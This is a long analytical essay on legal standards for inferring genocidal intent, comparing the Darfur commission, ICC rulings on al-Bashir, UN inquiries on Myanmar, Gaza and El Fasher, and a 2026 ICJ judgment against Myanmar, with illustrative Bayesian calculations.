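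Martin also points out that these debates often conflate the standard of proof with the rule of inference, which determines how someone may get from established facts to a conclusion about something they cannot observe, such as intent. Criminal courts combine a high standard with the strict test. It is less obvious which rule should go with a low standard, and judges disagreed about this in a case about Darfur.

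### How the rule changed the result in Darfur

In 2003, rebels in Darfur, in western Sudan, took up arms against the government. Government forces and allied militias called the Janjaweed attacked villages of the Fur, Masalit and Zaghawa peoples, whom the government saw as close to the rebels. The UN Security Council asked for a commission of inquiry to determine, among other things, whether the attacks were genocide. Antonio Cassese, the Yugoslav tribunal's first president, chaired the commission, which reported in January 2005.

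The commission found that government forces and militias had killed and raped civilians and destroyed villages across Darfur, but concluded that the government had not pursued a policy of genocide. The people who planned the attacks seemed to want to drive villagers from their homes, mainly for counter-insurgency.

The commission's best evidence came from the Wadi Saleh area, where attackers captured the inhabitants of a group of Fur villages and executed more than 200 men, most of whom they accused of being rebels, but left about 800 people alive. The authorities also allowed survivors to gather in camps where aid organisations could help them. The commission added that individual officials might still have had genocidal intent, which only a court could decide, and that the crimes it had found might be no less serious than genocide.

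The commission generally applied a low standard, looking for reliable evidence that someone could reasonably be suspected of a crime. But on genocide it also quoted the Yugoslav tribunal's warning that judges should convict only if intent is unequivocal, so it may have applied a stricter standard to intent. Either way, it compared two explanations and decided that expulsion was the better one.

In July 2008 the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals, took a different view and asked for a warrant to arrest Omar al-Bashir, then Sudan's president. The charges were genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. ICC judges issue a warrant if there are "reasonable grounds to believe" that a person committed a crime and if the arrest appears necessary. The prosecutor had no direct evidence of genocidal intent and relied entirely on inference.

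He also conceded to the judges that genocidal intent had to be the only reasonable inference from the evidence, although he added that the lower standard of proof applied at this stage. In the ICC's *Decision on the Prosecution's Application for a Warrant of Arrest* (2009), two of the three judges agreed that this was the law and applied that test. They approved a warrant for crimes against humanity and war crimes, but not for genocide.

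The majority accepted that government forces had subjected thousands of civilians to murder and rape, and had driven hundreds of thousands from their homes. They gave several reasons for thinking that this did not have to mean genocide:

- Attackers had often surrounded villages or arrived with tens or hundreds of vehicles and camels, yet in most attacks they neither killed nor injured the large majority of the inhabitants.
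- Government forces had not tried to stop people from crossing the border into Chad.
- The government had obstructed aid, most severely before July 2004, but Darfur later became the site of the world's largest humanitarian operation.
- If the government had tried to conceal its crimes, it could have been hiding war crimes rather than genocide.

The first two points are the most persuasive, because an army that wants to destroy a group has a reason to kill people it has surrounded and to stop others from escaping. The point about concealment is also sound. People hide many kinds of wrongdoing, so concealment does not show which kind they are hiding.

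The majority's treatment of official statements is less convincing. In April 2003 al-Bashir allegedly said that he "did not want any villages or prisoners, only scorched earth". Ahmad Harun, a deputy interior minister, allegedly told a public meeting that the authorities were ready to kill three-quarters of the people in Darfur so that a quarter could live. The judges thought the statements and documents in the case indicated only an intent to persecute. But Harun's remark, if he made it, describes killing most of a population. The judges replied that the prosecutor had not alleged genocidal intent when he charged Harun in an earlier case. This argument from missing charges has the same weakness as it did when the Court used it about Croatia.

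The two judges also described their test in two ways that are not equivalent. In paragraph 158, they said the only reasonable conclusion had to be that there were reasonable grounds to believe genocidal intent existed. In paragraph 159, they said they had to reject the charge if genocidal intent was only one of several reasonable conclusions. If an intent to destroy the group and an intent to expel it both explained the evidence reasonably well, everyone could agree that there were reasonable grounds to believe genocidal intent existed. The charge would then pass the test in paragraph 158 but fail the one in paragraph 159. In substance, the judges applied the test in paragraph 159.

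They defended this with the principle that doubts should favour the suspect, and with human rights law, which protects people from arrest without reasonable suspicion. They thought any other approach would either distort the law on inference or lower the standard for a warrant.

The third judge, Anita Ušacka, dissented. She argued that the majority was in effect asking the prosecutor to prove genocidal intent beyond reasonable doubt before trial. In her view, the inference only had to be reasonable, and it was. The ICC Office of the Prosecutor (2009) made a similar argument in its appeal, retreating from the test it had originally proposed. It argued that the law should not hold circumstantial evidence to a higher standard than direct evidence, especially on intent, for which direct evidence is rare.

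Two Sudanese organisations, a federation of trade unions and a legal defence group, supported the majority. They pointed out that the judges had to be "satisfied" that reasonable grounds existed, and interpreted this as requiring certainty that the standard had been met. They also argued that Ušacka and her colleagues agreed about the standard and disagreed only about the evidence.

In February 2010, five ICC appeal judges unanimously sided with the prosecutor. *Judgment on the appeal of the Prosecutor* (2010) explains that the court's standard of proof rises during a case. Judges need reasonable grounds to issue a warrant, "substantial grounds" to send the case to trial, and proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict. If genocidal intent is the only reasonable conclusion, the prosecutor has already eliminated every reasonable doubt about it, so requiring this for a warrant would set the same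 standard as for a conviction. The judges also cited a European human rights case in which reasonable suspicion meant evidence that a person "may have committed" an offence.

This argument is hard to answer. The majority was right that an arrest deprives someone of liberty, but the same is true of arrests for murder, and judges do not require proof beyond reasonable doubt for those. The word "satisfied" does not help the majority either, because a judge can be certain that there are reasonable grounds for suspicion and still be unsure that the suspect is guilty.

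The appeal judges sent the matter back to the pre-trial judges to decide whether the evidence against al-Bashir met the lower standard. In July 2010 the pre-trial judges found that it did and issued a second warrant, for three counts of genocide (Dabanga, *ICC judges issue second warrant*).

This warrant is compatible with the 2005 commission's conclusion. The commission thought expulsion was the better explanation, but the ICC judges only had to decide whether genocide was a reasonable one, and an explanation can be reasonable without being the most likely.

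### The difference in numbers

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes the difference between the two rules easier to see. It is simplest when we compare two explanations using odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Take an invented army that has emptied a region of a minority. Before looking at how its soldiers behaved, an investigator thinks that the army probably wanted only to expel the minority, and puts the odds of an intent to destroy at 1 to 4, or 20 per cent. She then learns that soldiers repeatedly killed people who were already fleeing. She judges this six times as probable if the army meant to destroy the group as if it meant only to expel it, which is a likelihood ratio of 6:

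1/4 × 6 = 6/4

There is now a 60 per cent chance that the army meant to destroy the group and a 40 per cent chance that it meant only to expel it. This may well satisfy the reasonable grounds standard, because a prudent person could reasonably conclude that the more likely explanation is true. But it clearly fails the strict test, because an explanation with a 40 per cent chance of being true is also reasonable.

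The strict test requires far stronger evidence. If expulsion stops being a reasonable explanation once its probability falls to 5 per cent, the odds of genocidal intent have to reach 19 to 1. Starting from odds of 1 to 4, this requires a likelihood ratio of 76 instead of 6.

The result also depends on the starting odds. A second investigator who began with even odds would reach 6 to 1, or about 86 per cent, from the same evidence. The two could agree on every fact and what it implied, and still disagree about the army's intent. Starting odds are hard to justify here because there are few comparable campaigns and people disagree about which of them were genocides.

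Tribunals do not assign numbers like these, openly or secretly. Nobody has the data to calculate how much more often genocidal armies kill fleeing civilians than other armies do, and courts have not defined reasonable doubt as a percentage. But the numbers help explain why a body can be right to infer genocidal intent under one rule and wrong to infer it under the other from the same evidence.

The calculation only works if the two explanations exclude each other. In the example, the 40 per cent is the chance that the army wanted to expel the minority but not to destroy it. The 60 per cent includes the chance that it wanted both, since an army might kill a large part of a group and drive out the rest, as Bosnian Serb forces did at Srebrenica. The investigator could therefore be certain that the army wanted to expel the minority and still think there was a 60 per cent chance that it also wanted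 to destroy it.

Evidence of a plan to expel is therefore not in itself evidence against genocide. In its 2015 judgment, the ICJ repeated an earlier statement that ethnic cleansing can happen in parallel with genocidal acts and may help reveal the intent behind them. According to *The Only Reasonable Inference* (Klamberg, 2026), the judges in the Myanmar case agreed that genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference but need not be the only intent. An alternative explanation rules out a finding of genocide only if it accounts for the evidence without any intent to destroy.

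So even under the strict test, a government cannot escape a finding of genocide just by showing that its army was also fighting rebels or clearing land. But to find an intent to destroy as well as an intent to expel, judges need evidence that the intent to expel would not explain on its own.

### Which rule the Mission applied

The Mission acknowledged the strict test in paragraph 1415 of its detailed findings. Citing paragraph 373 of the Bosnia judgment, it wrote that establishing genocidal intent beyond reasonable doubt required "the only inference that could reasonably follow from the acts in question". But it described this as a requirement of the criminal standard, and it had already explained that its own standard was lower. It did not say which rule it would use instead.

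Some of the Mission's wording suggests the looser rule. In paragraph 1418, it described its task as checking whether the Rohingya case contained the factors that had allowed a "reasonable inference" of genocidal intent in other cases. It wrote that hate speech and persecution could be indicators from which "to reasonably infer" such intent. It concluded that the factors "allowing the inference" were present, which also fits the looser rule, since someone else could reasonably decline to draw an inference that the factors merely allow.

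Other passages suggest that the Mission applied the strict test. It tried to exclude other explanations, which the looser rule did not require. But it said only that expulsion was "difficult" to regard as a reasonable explanation, not that it was unreasonable.

The Mission took its general list of relevant factors from Ušacka's dissent in the al-Bashir case. Using her list did not commit the Mission to her view of the law, but its method suits her rule much better than the majority's. Finding the features of past genocides in a new case can show that genocidal intent is a reasonable explanation, but not that it is the only one.

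In 2018 the Mission most likely applied the looser rule and borrowed some of the strict test's vocabulary. The looser rule was appropriate because the Mission wanted prosecutors to investigate six named officers. An investigation comes before a warrant, and the ICC's appeal judges had held that the strict test was too demanding even for a warrant.

The Mission's definition of reasonable grounds, however, was more demanding than the one the ICC's appeal judges relied on. The Mission required enough evidence for a prudent person to conclude that something had occurred, whereas the European case the judges cited required only enough to conclude that a person may have committed an offence. A 60 per cent chance of genocidal intent would probably meet both definitions, but a 40 per cent chance would probably meet only the ICC's.

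The Mission should have told readers which rule it was using. It could have written that genocidal intent was a reasonable inference from the evidence, that expulsion alone was a less convincing explanation, and that a court would have to decide whether the evidence ruled out expulsion alone. This would have supported the same recommendations and kept readers from taking "warrant an inference" to mean that the Mission had ruled out every other explanation.

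Some of the reasons the ICC majority gave in 2009 for refusing the genocide charge against al-Bashir also apply to the Mission's evidence on Myanmar. Most of the Rohingya in the attacked townships survived, and hundreds of thousands of them crossed the border. Senior General Min Aung Hlaing's reference to an "unfinished job" was also vaguer than what al-Bashir and Harun had allegedly said.

At Min Gyi, however, soldiers killed people they had trapped or captured. The ICC judges had emphasised that attackers in Darfur surrounded villages and then left most people alive, and the 2005 commission had likewise treated the sparing of captives at Wadi Saleh as evidence against genocidal intent. The killings at Min Gyi are evidence for it. Judges following the 2009 approach might still have refused a genocide charge on the Mission's 2018 findings, but they would have had to explain these killings.

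In 2019 the Mission in effect adopted the strict test, but it did not raise its standard of proof. It therefore claimed to have reasonable grounds to conclude that genocidal intent was the only reasonable inference, which sounds contradictory.

### The same test in Gaza and Sudan

In September 2025, the UN commission of inquiry on the Occupied Palestinian Territory and Israel combined the low standard and the strict test more openly. Navi Pillay, a former UN human rights chief, chaired the commission, and Christopher Sidoti, a former member of the Myanmar Mission, sat on it. It concluded on reasonable grounds that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza, through the same four kinds of act that the Mission had found in Myanmar.

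The commission said it was applying the Court's test from the Bosnia case. It treated statements by Israeli leaders as direct evidence of genocidal intent. It also examined how Israeli forces conducted the war, including the restrictions on food and other essentials, and found that genocidal intent was the only reasonable inference. Israel rejected the report as false and said it was fighting Hamas, the armed group that had attacked it on 7 October 2023.

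The low standard and the strict test are compatible if they apply to different steps. The commission can use the reasonable-grounds standard to establish facts, such as who attacked a building or blocked a convoy. It can then ask whether those facts, taken as true, have any reasonable explanation other than genocidal intent. This approach also avoids the apparent contradiction in the Mission's 2019 conclusion, although the Mission did not explain its reasoning this way.

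However, the final conclusion cannot be more certain than the facts it depends on. If an inference needs three independent facts to be true and each is 80 per cent certain, the chance that all three are true is only about 51 per cent:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

Genocidal intent might be the only reasonable explanation if all three facts were true, but there is nearly an even chance that at least one is false. The real loss of certainty could be much smaller, because facts about a single military campaign are rarely independent and an inference may not need every one of them. Still, a UN body that applies the strict test to facts established only on reasonable grounds has not proved intent to the standard of a court that must be fully convinced. The Court would have to examine the facts again under its own standard.

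The Gaza commission was still clearer than the Mission had been in 2018, because it stated its test and committed itself to excluding the alternatives, so readers can check whether it did. The difficult question is whether Israel's declared aim of defeating Hamas explains its conduct without an intent to destroy Palestinians as a group. A state can have both, so showing that Israel had this aim does not rule out genocidal intent. Evidence that Israel used far more force than the aim required is not enough to prove genocidal intent either, since disproportionate force can have other causes, including indifference to civilian deaths.

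The Gaza commission's reliance on leaders' statements could reduce the need for inference, but only if the statements are clear. An official who talks about destroying an enemy may mean an armed group or a whole people. Deciding which one requires inference from context, much as it does for Min Aung Hlaing's "unfinished job". The commission had an advantage over the Mission because several of the statements it relied on came from people directing the war.

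In February 2026, the UN's fact-finding mission for Sudan used the strict test in a report on El Fasher, a city in Darfur. The Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group that grew out of the Janjaweed, had captured the city the previous October after a siege of about 18 months. The mission found that the group's conduct bore the hallmarks of genocide, and that the only reasonable inference was an intent to destroy the Zaghawa and Fur communities there, in whole or in part. The 2005 commission had examined the treatment of three peoples, including these two.

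The two UN bodies reached different conclusions about Darfur partly because they had different evidence. The 2005 commission relied on the fact that attackers had spared most of their captives and that survivors could get aid. At El Fasher, the later mission described a siege that starved the inhabitants, followed by mass killings in which fighters attacked people trying to escape. It also had fighters' declarations that they wanted to eliminate non-Arab communities. An intent to expel people explains this evidence much less well, because fighters who only wanted people to leave would have had no reason to starve them inside the city or kill them on the way out.

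## How the International Court of Justice tested the inference in 2026

In September 2019 the Mission claimed that genocidal intent was the only reasonable conclusion from Myanmar's conduct, but it used a low standard of proof and never heard a defence. On 11 November 2019 The Gambia brought a case against Myanmar at the International Court of Justice, on behalf of the 57 members of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation. The Court heard both sides and applied the same strict test with a much higher standard of proof. On 19 November 2026 the judges found by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide.

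### Myanmar's defence

Myanmar's Independent Commission of Enquiry gave part of the country's answer in its January 2020 report. The commission accepted that some members of the security forces had probably committed war crimes, including killing innocent villagers and destroying their homes. It attributed these crimes to disproportionate force in a conflict with ARSA and found no evidence of an intent to destroy the Rohingya.

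The commission's admission of war crimes is more useful as evidence than its denial of genocidal intent. A government's commission is unlikely to invent war crimes by that government's army, though this one had a reason to concede a lesser crime, because the Court was due to rule on emergency measures three days later. Its failure to find evidence of intent is meaningful only if it looked in the right places. It could speak to serving officers, which the Mission could not, but officers have strong reason to deny a plan of genocide. It did not interview the refugees in Bangladesh, who had seen most of the attacks.

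At the hearings from 12 to 29 January 2026, Myanmar maintained that its operations were a legitimate response to terrorism, according to IIMM's *The Gambia v. Myanmar Case at the ICJ*. Opinio Juris reported that its lawyers argued that violence so uneven across the region and confined to short periods was inconsistent with a plan of extermination. They were right that it was uneven, since UNOSAT found damage in 69 per cent of the settlements in Maungdaw township but only 9 per cent in Rathedaung. This is evidence against a plan to kill every Rohingya, but The Gambia did not have to prove such a plan, because an intent to destroy a substantial part of the group is enough.

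Myanmar also attacked the evidence. Its counsel argued that the Court could not rely on the Mission's findings at all, because the Mission had applied a lower standard of proof. They said that a report deserved no extra weight for coming from the UN, and that judges should look at its sources, method and quality, and at the access its writers had to events. They urged the Court to be sceptical of anonymous witnesses and prepared testimony. They also objected that The Gambia had submitted only a few witness statements from the Mechanism, the UN body that collects evidence for criminal trials, and argued that this weakened the older reports too.

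### The Gambia's replies

The Gambia pointed out that the Court had relied on a UN report before. In the Bosnia case, the judges gave "considerable authority" to the UN Secretary-General's report on the fall of Srebrenica because its sources were comprehensive and its writers were independent. The Gambia also accused Myanmar of trying to disqualify the Mission over gaps that Myanmar had caused by refusing to cooperate.

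That second reply is partly fair. A government that keeps investigators out should not benefit from the missing evidence. But even if a judge blames Myanmar for its absence, the judge still doesn't know what that evidence would have shown.

Myanmar's argument about the lower standard fails for a simpler reason, which is that it confuses the Mission's conclusions with the evidence behind them. Suppose a judge starts with even odds on whether soldiers killed captives in a certain village, and then receives three independent accounts, each four times as probable if the killings happened as if they did not. One account brings the probability to 80 per cent, two bring it to 94 per cent and three to more than 98 per cent. An investigator working on reasonable grounds might have stopped after the first account. A judge who needs near certainty has to go on, but has no reason to throw the first account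 away. (The sum assumes that the three accounts really are independent, which was the main weakness of some of the Mission's corroboration.)

The two sides agreed that the Court had to be "fully convinced" but disagreed about what this meant. Philippe Sands, for The Gambia, said that "fully convinced" was the Court's own standard and that judges should not import "beyond reasonable doubt" from criminal trials. Myanmar's counsel replied that the two standards were comparable, and that The Gambia avoided the criminal one because it could not meet it. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic wrote in his two-part analysis of the judgment for EJIL: Talk!, *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (2026), that the standard in the Court's earlier genocide cases was for all practical purposes indistinguishable from the criminal one.

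To show intent, The Gambia relied on four indicators from the Croatia case: the attacks' scale, nature and gravity, and whether they targeted the group specifically. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case* describes The Gambia's argument that the military had carefully coordinated attacks across many villages, and that intent followed from this pattern. According to The New York Times' *Myanmar* (2026), Sands told the judges that Myanmar "merely asserts" a counter-terrorism motive, and that such a large and systematic campaign went far beyond any military goal.

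This argument works well against the claim that the army was only fighting ARSA, but poorly against the claim that it wanted to drive the Rohingya out, because a campaign of expulsion also goes beyond any military goal. The Gambia came closer to answering the second claim when it argued that attacks on children at such a scale had no other conceivable explanation. That goes too far, since the attacks could have been meant to spread terror, but expulsion explains attacks on children much less well than it explains burned houses.

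### How much weight the Court gave the evidence

In paragraph 80 of the judgment, the Court confirmed that a finding of genocide requires "fully conclusive" evidence and that the certainty required depends on how serious the allegation is. Judge Hilary Charlesworth, who was in the majority, had invited her colleagues to take a different approach, and treated the standard as reserved for genocide. In EJIL: Talk!, Milanovic disagreed with her reading. He thought the Court would require the same certainty before finding that a state had committed crimes against humanity or war crimes, and noted that it had never said otherwise.

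If Milanovic is right, the standard of proof does not give states special protection from a charge of genocide. Genocide is harder to prove than other atrocities because of the intent it requires and the rule that this intent must be the only reasonable inference. A lower standard would have made it easier to establish what happened at Min Gyi, but the evidence on that was already strong.

The Court rejected Myanmar's argument that the Mission's findings should not be relied on at all. It held that the Mission's lower standard called for some caution. But it judged the Mission's methods rigorous and its work, on the whole, even more credible than similar sources in earlier cases, although the investigators had never entered Myanmar. This assessment covered how the Mission established facts, and the Court still had to decide for itself what those facts implied about intent.

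The judges gave considerable weight to evidence from the Mechanism, which had provided both parties with 40 detailed witness statements, nine analytical reports, notes of meetings with two military defectors, and a sworn statement by its head, Nicholas Koumjian. According to the Mechanism, the judges gave this weight to the witness statements and six of its reports because its methods were demanding. Myanmar could not easily attack this material, since both sides had relied on it extensively.

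Still, collecting a statement carefully does not prove that it is true. The Mechanism redacted some material to hide the identities of people at particular risk, which makes it harder for an opponent to check their accounts. Only a few people testified in person: three witnesses and an expert for The Gambia, and one witness for Myanmar.

From all this, the Court found that the security forces had killed thousands of Rohingya civilians, committed widespread sexual violence and extreme violence against children, and attacked people as they fled. The Court's president, Yuji Iwasawa, read out these findings, according to ABC News' *In a landmark judgment, top UN court says Myanmar committed genocide* (2026). The findings closely match the Mission's account.

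### What Myanmar's refusal to cooperate could prove

In paragraphs 128 to 131 of the judgment, the Court treated Myanmar's non-cooperation as a question of evidential weight. It did not include non-cooperation among the factors from which it inferred genocidal intent. The Court was right to do this, because a refusal to cooperate can affect a case in several ways, some much safer than others.

The safest response to a lack of access is to accept other kinds of evidence. In its first case, about British warships that struck mines in Albanian waters, the Court held in 1949 that a state without access to the territory where events took place should have more freedom to rely on circumstantial evidence. Under this rule, a judge can accept refugees' accounts and satellite images in place of a visit to the village, without assuming anything about what the other state is hiding.

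A judge could go further and assume that the missing documents would have hurt the state that withheld them. This is often reasonable, but a document can hurt a state without showing genocide. An order to drive every Rohingya out of Maungdaw would have been very damaging to Myanmar, and its generals would have had good reason to hide it, but it would have supported expulsion rather than genocide. If the generals would have been equally likely to hide an order for genocide, the fact that they hid something has a likelihood ratio of 1 and cannot help a judge decide between expulsion and genocide.

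In January 2020 the Court ordered Myanmar to prevent the destruction of evidence and ensure its preservation, and in 2026 it found that Myanmar had violated this order. Destroying evidence is worse than refusing to share it, and the finding makes Myanmar's complaints about gaps in the record much less persuasive. But it doesn't establish which crime the lost evidence would have revealed.

### The factors behind the inference of intent

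Before considering intent, the Court decided which genocidal acts Myanmar's forces had committed. The Gambia alleged the same four that the Mission had found, and the Court accepted three. *International Court of Justice's judgment on Myanmar's genocide of Rohingya people* (deHahn, 2026) reports that the three were killing, serious bodily or mental harm, and measures to prevent births, and that the Court did not find enough evidence that restrictions on basic goods and services amounted to destructive living conditions. *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained* cites paragraph 372 of the judgment for the act that The Gambia failed to prove. That paragraph ends the Court's discussion of births, so the two accounts may disagree about which act was not proved.

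The Court then grouped the evidence of intent under four headings, in paragraphs 390 to 437. These headings overlap heavily with the five sets of factors the Mission used in 2018.

| What the Court relied on | Closest match in the Mission's 2018 findings | Would expulsion alone explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, hate speech, earlier operations and forced displacement | Persecution and hate speech; plans to change the population | Yes |
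| Selective burning of Rohingya villages, then razing and resettlement | Organised plan; plans to change the population | Yes |
| Sexual violence and attacks on children | Choice of victims; brutality | Only in part |
| The systematic nature and scale of the attacks | Organised plan; brutality | Mostly |

The last column is an assessment of the evidence, not the Court's own view. Most of these factors are much stronger evidence against a legitimate counter-insurgency campaign than against expulsion. The most awkward case is forced displacement, which the Court listed as context that supported the inference. Mass displacement is almost certain if an army wants only to expel people. It cannot be much more probable if the army also wants to destroy them, so it should not lead a judge to favour genocide over expulsion.

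The Court concluded that Myanmar had portrayed the Rohingya as both subhuman and a violent threat, and that this contributed to a climate in which people could target the group for destruction. But it held by 14 votes to one that Myanmar had not directly and publicly incited private persons to commit genocide. The two conclusions are compatible because hate speech can prepare people for violence without calling for it. The Court discussed Senior General Min Aung Hlaing's statements and a network of military Facebook accounts as part of this hate speech, whereas the Mission had treated commanders' words as a separate group of factors.

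The third heading, "acts that violate the foundations" of the group, resembles a phrase in the Yugoslav tribunal's 1996 decision on Radovan Karadžić, on which the Mission had also relied. It covers sexual violence and attacks on children. The Court said the sexual violence had degraded the victims and their communities "to an extreme degree". This language raises the same problem as the Mission's remarks about social cohesion, because degrading a community does not physically destroy it.

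According to deHahn, the Court also wrote that it was difficult to explain the targeting of children by anything other than their membership in the group. This supports the definition's requirement that the perpetrator attack people as members of a group. An army expelling the Rohingya would also choose its victims by group, so the remark does not establish what the army wanted to do to them.

The Court devoted most space to scale. It found that the security forces had killed 1.2 per cent of the Rohingya in Myanmar with genocidal intent. If the death toll was 10,000, that implies a population of about 830,000:

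10,000 ÷ 0.012 ≈ 833,000

This is a small share for a finding that the Tatmadaw meant to destroy a substantial part of the group. At Srebrenica, Bosnian Serb forces killed some 8,000 of the roughly 40,000 Muslims in the enclave, or about a fifth. The judges therefore had to infer that the Tatmadaw meant to destroy many more Rohingya than it killed. That inference is harder to draw, though still possible because people can escape.

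The average also hides large differences between villages. At Min Gyi, where a river trapped people on three sides, volunteers counted at least 400 dead among about 4,300 Rohingya residents, which is more than 9 per cent and nearly eight times the Court's overall figure. If soldiers generally killed a much larger share of people who could not get away, this would suggest that many survivors elsewhere lived because they could escape. But Min Gyi is known for its massacre and cannot represent every village where people were trapped. A proper test would compare death rates in many villages with and without an escape route, including those where soldiers caught people and let them go.

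In paragraphs 262 to 270, the Court made separate findings of fact about attacks on people who were already fleeing, but it did not list these attacks as a separate factor. This is surprising, because they are some of the best evidence against expulsion as the aim. The Court also left Myanmar's failure to punish its soldiers off the list, though the Mission had counted it as a factor in 2019, and treated it as a separate breach of the Convention.

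### Ruling out other explanations

The Court set out the only-reasonable-inference test in paragraphs 438 to 443 and used the next 25 paragraphs to consider other explanations for Myanmar's conduct. The Mission had addressed the same question in five paragraphs in 2018. The Court accepted that ARSA had attacked police and army posts, but found many features of Myanmar's operations "inconsistent with an intent to carry out counter-insurgency operations".

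Discussing the laws of war, Milanovic gave a good reason to reject this defence. The victims of the vast majority of the killings and other violence in the case were already in the army's power. A commander can sometimes defend civilian deaths as an unintended result of attacking a military target, but he cannot defend shooting captives on a sandbank that way. The Court also held that a killing does not have to break the laws of war to count as a genocidal act.

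The Court also held that genocidal intent need not be the only intent. Milanovic, in the first part of his analysis for EJIL: Talk!, considered this the Court's most important clarification of the test. But the rule can be misused. Almost any other aim is compatible with genocidal intent, so if courts could reject an alternative explanation just for being compatible, almost no alternative could defeat a charge of genocide. Klamberg argues that courts need a method for testing whether the evidence supports each alternative and whether that alternative excludes genocidal intent.

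His method works well when the alternative explanation is counter-insurgency. There was an insurgency, but fighting it does not explain killing captives, mutilating women or burning people in locked houses, so those acts must have another explanation.

Expulsion is harder to rule out as an explanation. Judges on both sides could accept that the army wanted to drive the Rohingya out, but they disagreed about whether that aim explained everything the army did. A judge who thinks it did not should rest the case on the killing of people who were already fleeing or captured, and say why the aim of spreading terror does not account for those killings.

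### The six judges who disagreed

Vice-President Julia Sebutinde and Judges Tomka, Abraham, Xue, Nolte and Kress voted against the finding of genocide and wrote a joint dissent. They had no doubt that Myanmar's forces had committed serious human rights violations. But they thought forced displacement and collective punishment could each reasonably explain what had happened, so they did not consider genocidal intent the only reasonable explanation.

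Claus Kress and Navi Pillay were temporary judges, chosen by Myanmar and The Gambia respectively, and voted on opposite sides. Pillay had also chaired the UN commission that found genocide in Gaza. Without them the vote would have been eight to five. If two of the nine judges in the majority had voted the other way, Myanmar would have won on this point by eight votes to seven. The majorities were much larger on other breaches. The Court found by 11 votes to four that Myanmar had failed to punish those responsible, and by 14 to one that it had not passed the laws the Convention requires.

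According to Milanovic's first reaction on EJIL: Talk!, *Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the dissenters mainly accused the majority of reading "destruction" somewhat more loosely than the Court had before and of becoming substantially more flexible about evidence. They thought the evidence from the UN bodies did not support the inference even if every fact in it was true.

This last point explains why more evidence of the same kind would not have persuaded them. Take the invented army from the discussion of Bayes' rule, where learning that soldiers had killed fleeing people raised the chance of an intent to destroy from 20 to 60 per cent. That calculation treated the killings as certain. If the investigator is only 80 per cent sure that they happened, and would return to her original 20 per cent if they had not, her estimate is:

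0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.52

Complete proof of the killings would therefore raise her estimate only from 52 to 60 per cent. To raise it much further, she would need evidence that better distinguishes the two aims, such as an order, a planning document or a credible account from inside the headquarters.

Milanovic thought the dissenters' criticism was partly right. He concluded that the majority kept the strict test and the high standard of proof, and interpreted genocidal intent only a little more loosely than before, but assessed the evidence overall substantially more flexibly. He still considered its approach legitimate on the whole, but left open whether he would have decided the case the same way. He also thought that judges' underlying values inevitably affected their conclusions.

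The Court could hardly have avoided some change. In the Bosnia and Croatia cases, it could work from the judgments of the Yugoslav tribunal, which had tried many of the people involved, and it had good reason to stay consistent with those judgments. But no international tribunal had tried anyone for the 2017 attacks. If the Court had insisted on criminal convictions first, a state could have avoided a finding of genocide by keeping its generals from being tried.

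This justifies using UN investigators in place of a tribunal, but not drawing a weaker inference from what they found. A criminal trial usually examines the defendant's state of mind in detail, using his orders and his colleagues' testimony. The Mission and the Mechanism had far less evidence of that kind, so one might have expected the Court to be more cautious about intent in this case than in the earlier ones.

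Cohen and Shany (2026), in *Gambia v. Myanmar*, argue that the Court's approach makes it hard to distinguish genocide from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and that this will not necessarily strengthen the Convention's protections. Their concern is justified for factors that any brutal expulsion would produce, because a court that relied only on discrimination, selective burning, resettlement and scale could find genocide in nearly every large campaign of ethnic cleansing. Croatia presented evidence of that general type, and the Court rejected its claim in 2015.

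The dissenters are more persuasive on most of the items on the majority's list, but their alternative explanations do not easily account for why soldiers shot people in a river and locked women in burning houses. Collective punishment is probably the best of those alternatives, since an army that wants revenge may kill people who are already leaving. It is a less convincing explanation for the killing of babies, and for an operation across three townships. On this evidence, an intent to destroy part of the group is the more probable explanation, but it is a close question whether the alternatives are weak enough to be unreasonable, so a vote of nine to six is unsurprising.

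Myanmar's government called the ruling unfair and a "great disappointment", according to AFP's *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (2026). The judgment is final and binding, but the Court has no means of enforcing it beyond reporting Myanmar to the UN Security Council. Myanmar has two years to report what it has done to restore the Rohingya's homes and property and what compensation it proposes.

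### How far the judgment vindicates the Mission

The Court reached the same conclusion as the Mission under a far stricter standard of proof. How strongly this supports the Mission's inference depends on whether the judges had new evidence or only re-examined the Mission's.

| Evidence before the Court | New since 2019? | What it mainly helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| 40 witness statements from the Mechanism | Yes | What soldiers did |
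| Notes of meetings with two defectors | Yes | How the army worked from inside |
| The Mechanism's nine reports | Yes, partly about older material | Hate speech, seizure of land, the army's command |
| Three eyewitnesses in closed session | Yes, as testimony in court | What soldiers did |
| The Mission's reports | No | Nearly every part of the case |
| UNOSAT's count of 392 damaged settlements | No | The extent of the burning |

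The Mechanism's reports added detail on subjects including the army's Western Command, ARSA's weapons, and the government's encouragement of Buddhists from Bangladesh to settle in Rakhine State. The report on weapons was especially useful because the Mission's witnesses had been reluctant to talk about ARSA. The three eyewitnesses also answered questions in front of the judges, which nobody had done as a Mission interviewee.

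But the new evidence was not fully independent of the old. The Mission had handed its files to the Mechanism in 2019, and both bodies drew many of their witnesses from the same refugee community. The Court also concentrated on places the Mission had already made prominent. All five locations where the Mission had found large massacres appear in the judgment, including the three that the judges examined at greatest length (Min Gyi, Chut Pyin and Maung Nu). This is a sensible way to run a trial, but it means the Court tested the Mission's strongest examples rather than a fresh sample of villages.

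Some of the agreement is repetition, as with UNOSAT's figure of 392 settlements. The death toll has broader support, from MSF's surveys and the volunteers' lists, but the Mission already had both in 2018.

The new evidence also added little about the generals' intent, where the Mission's case most needed support. Forty more statements make it harder to doubt that soldiers committed atrocities, but even Myanmar's own commission had partly accepted that. The two defectors could in principle have helped show what the generals wanted, but a note of a meeting is weaker evidence than a signed statement, and an ordinary soldier can usually report only the orders that reached him.

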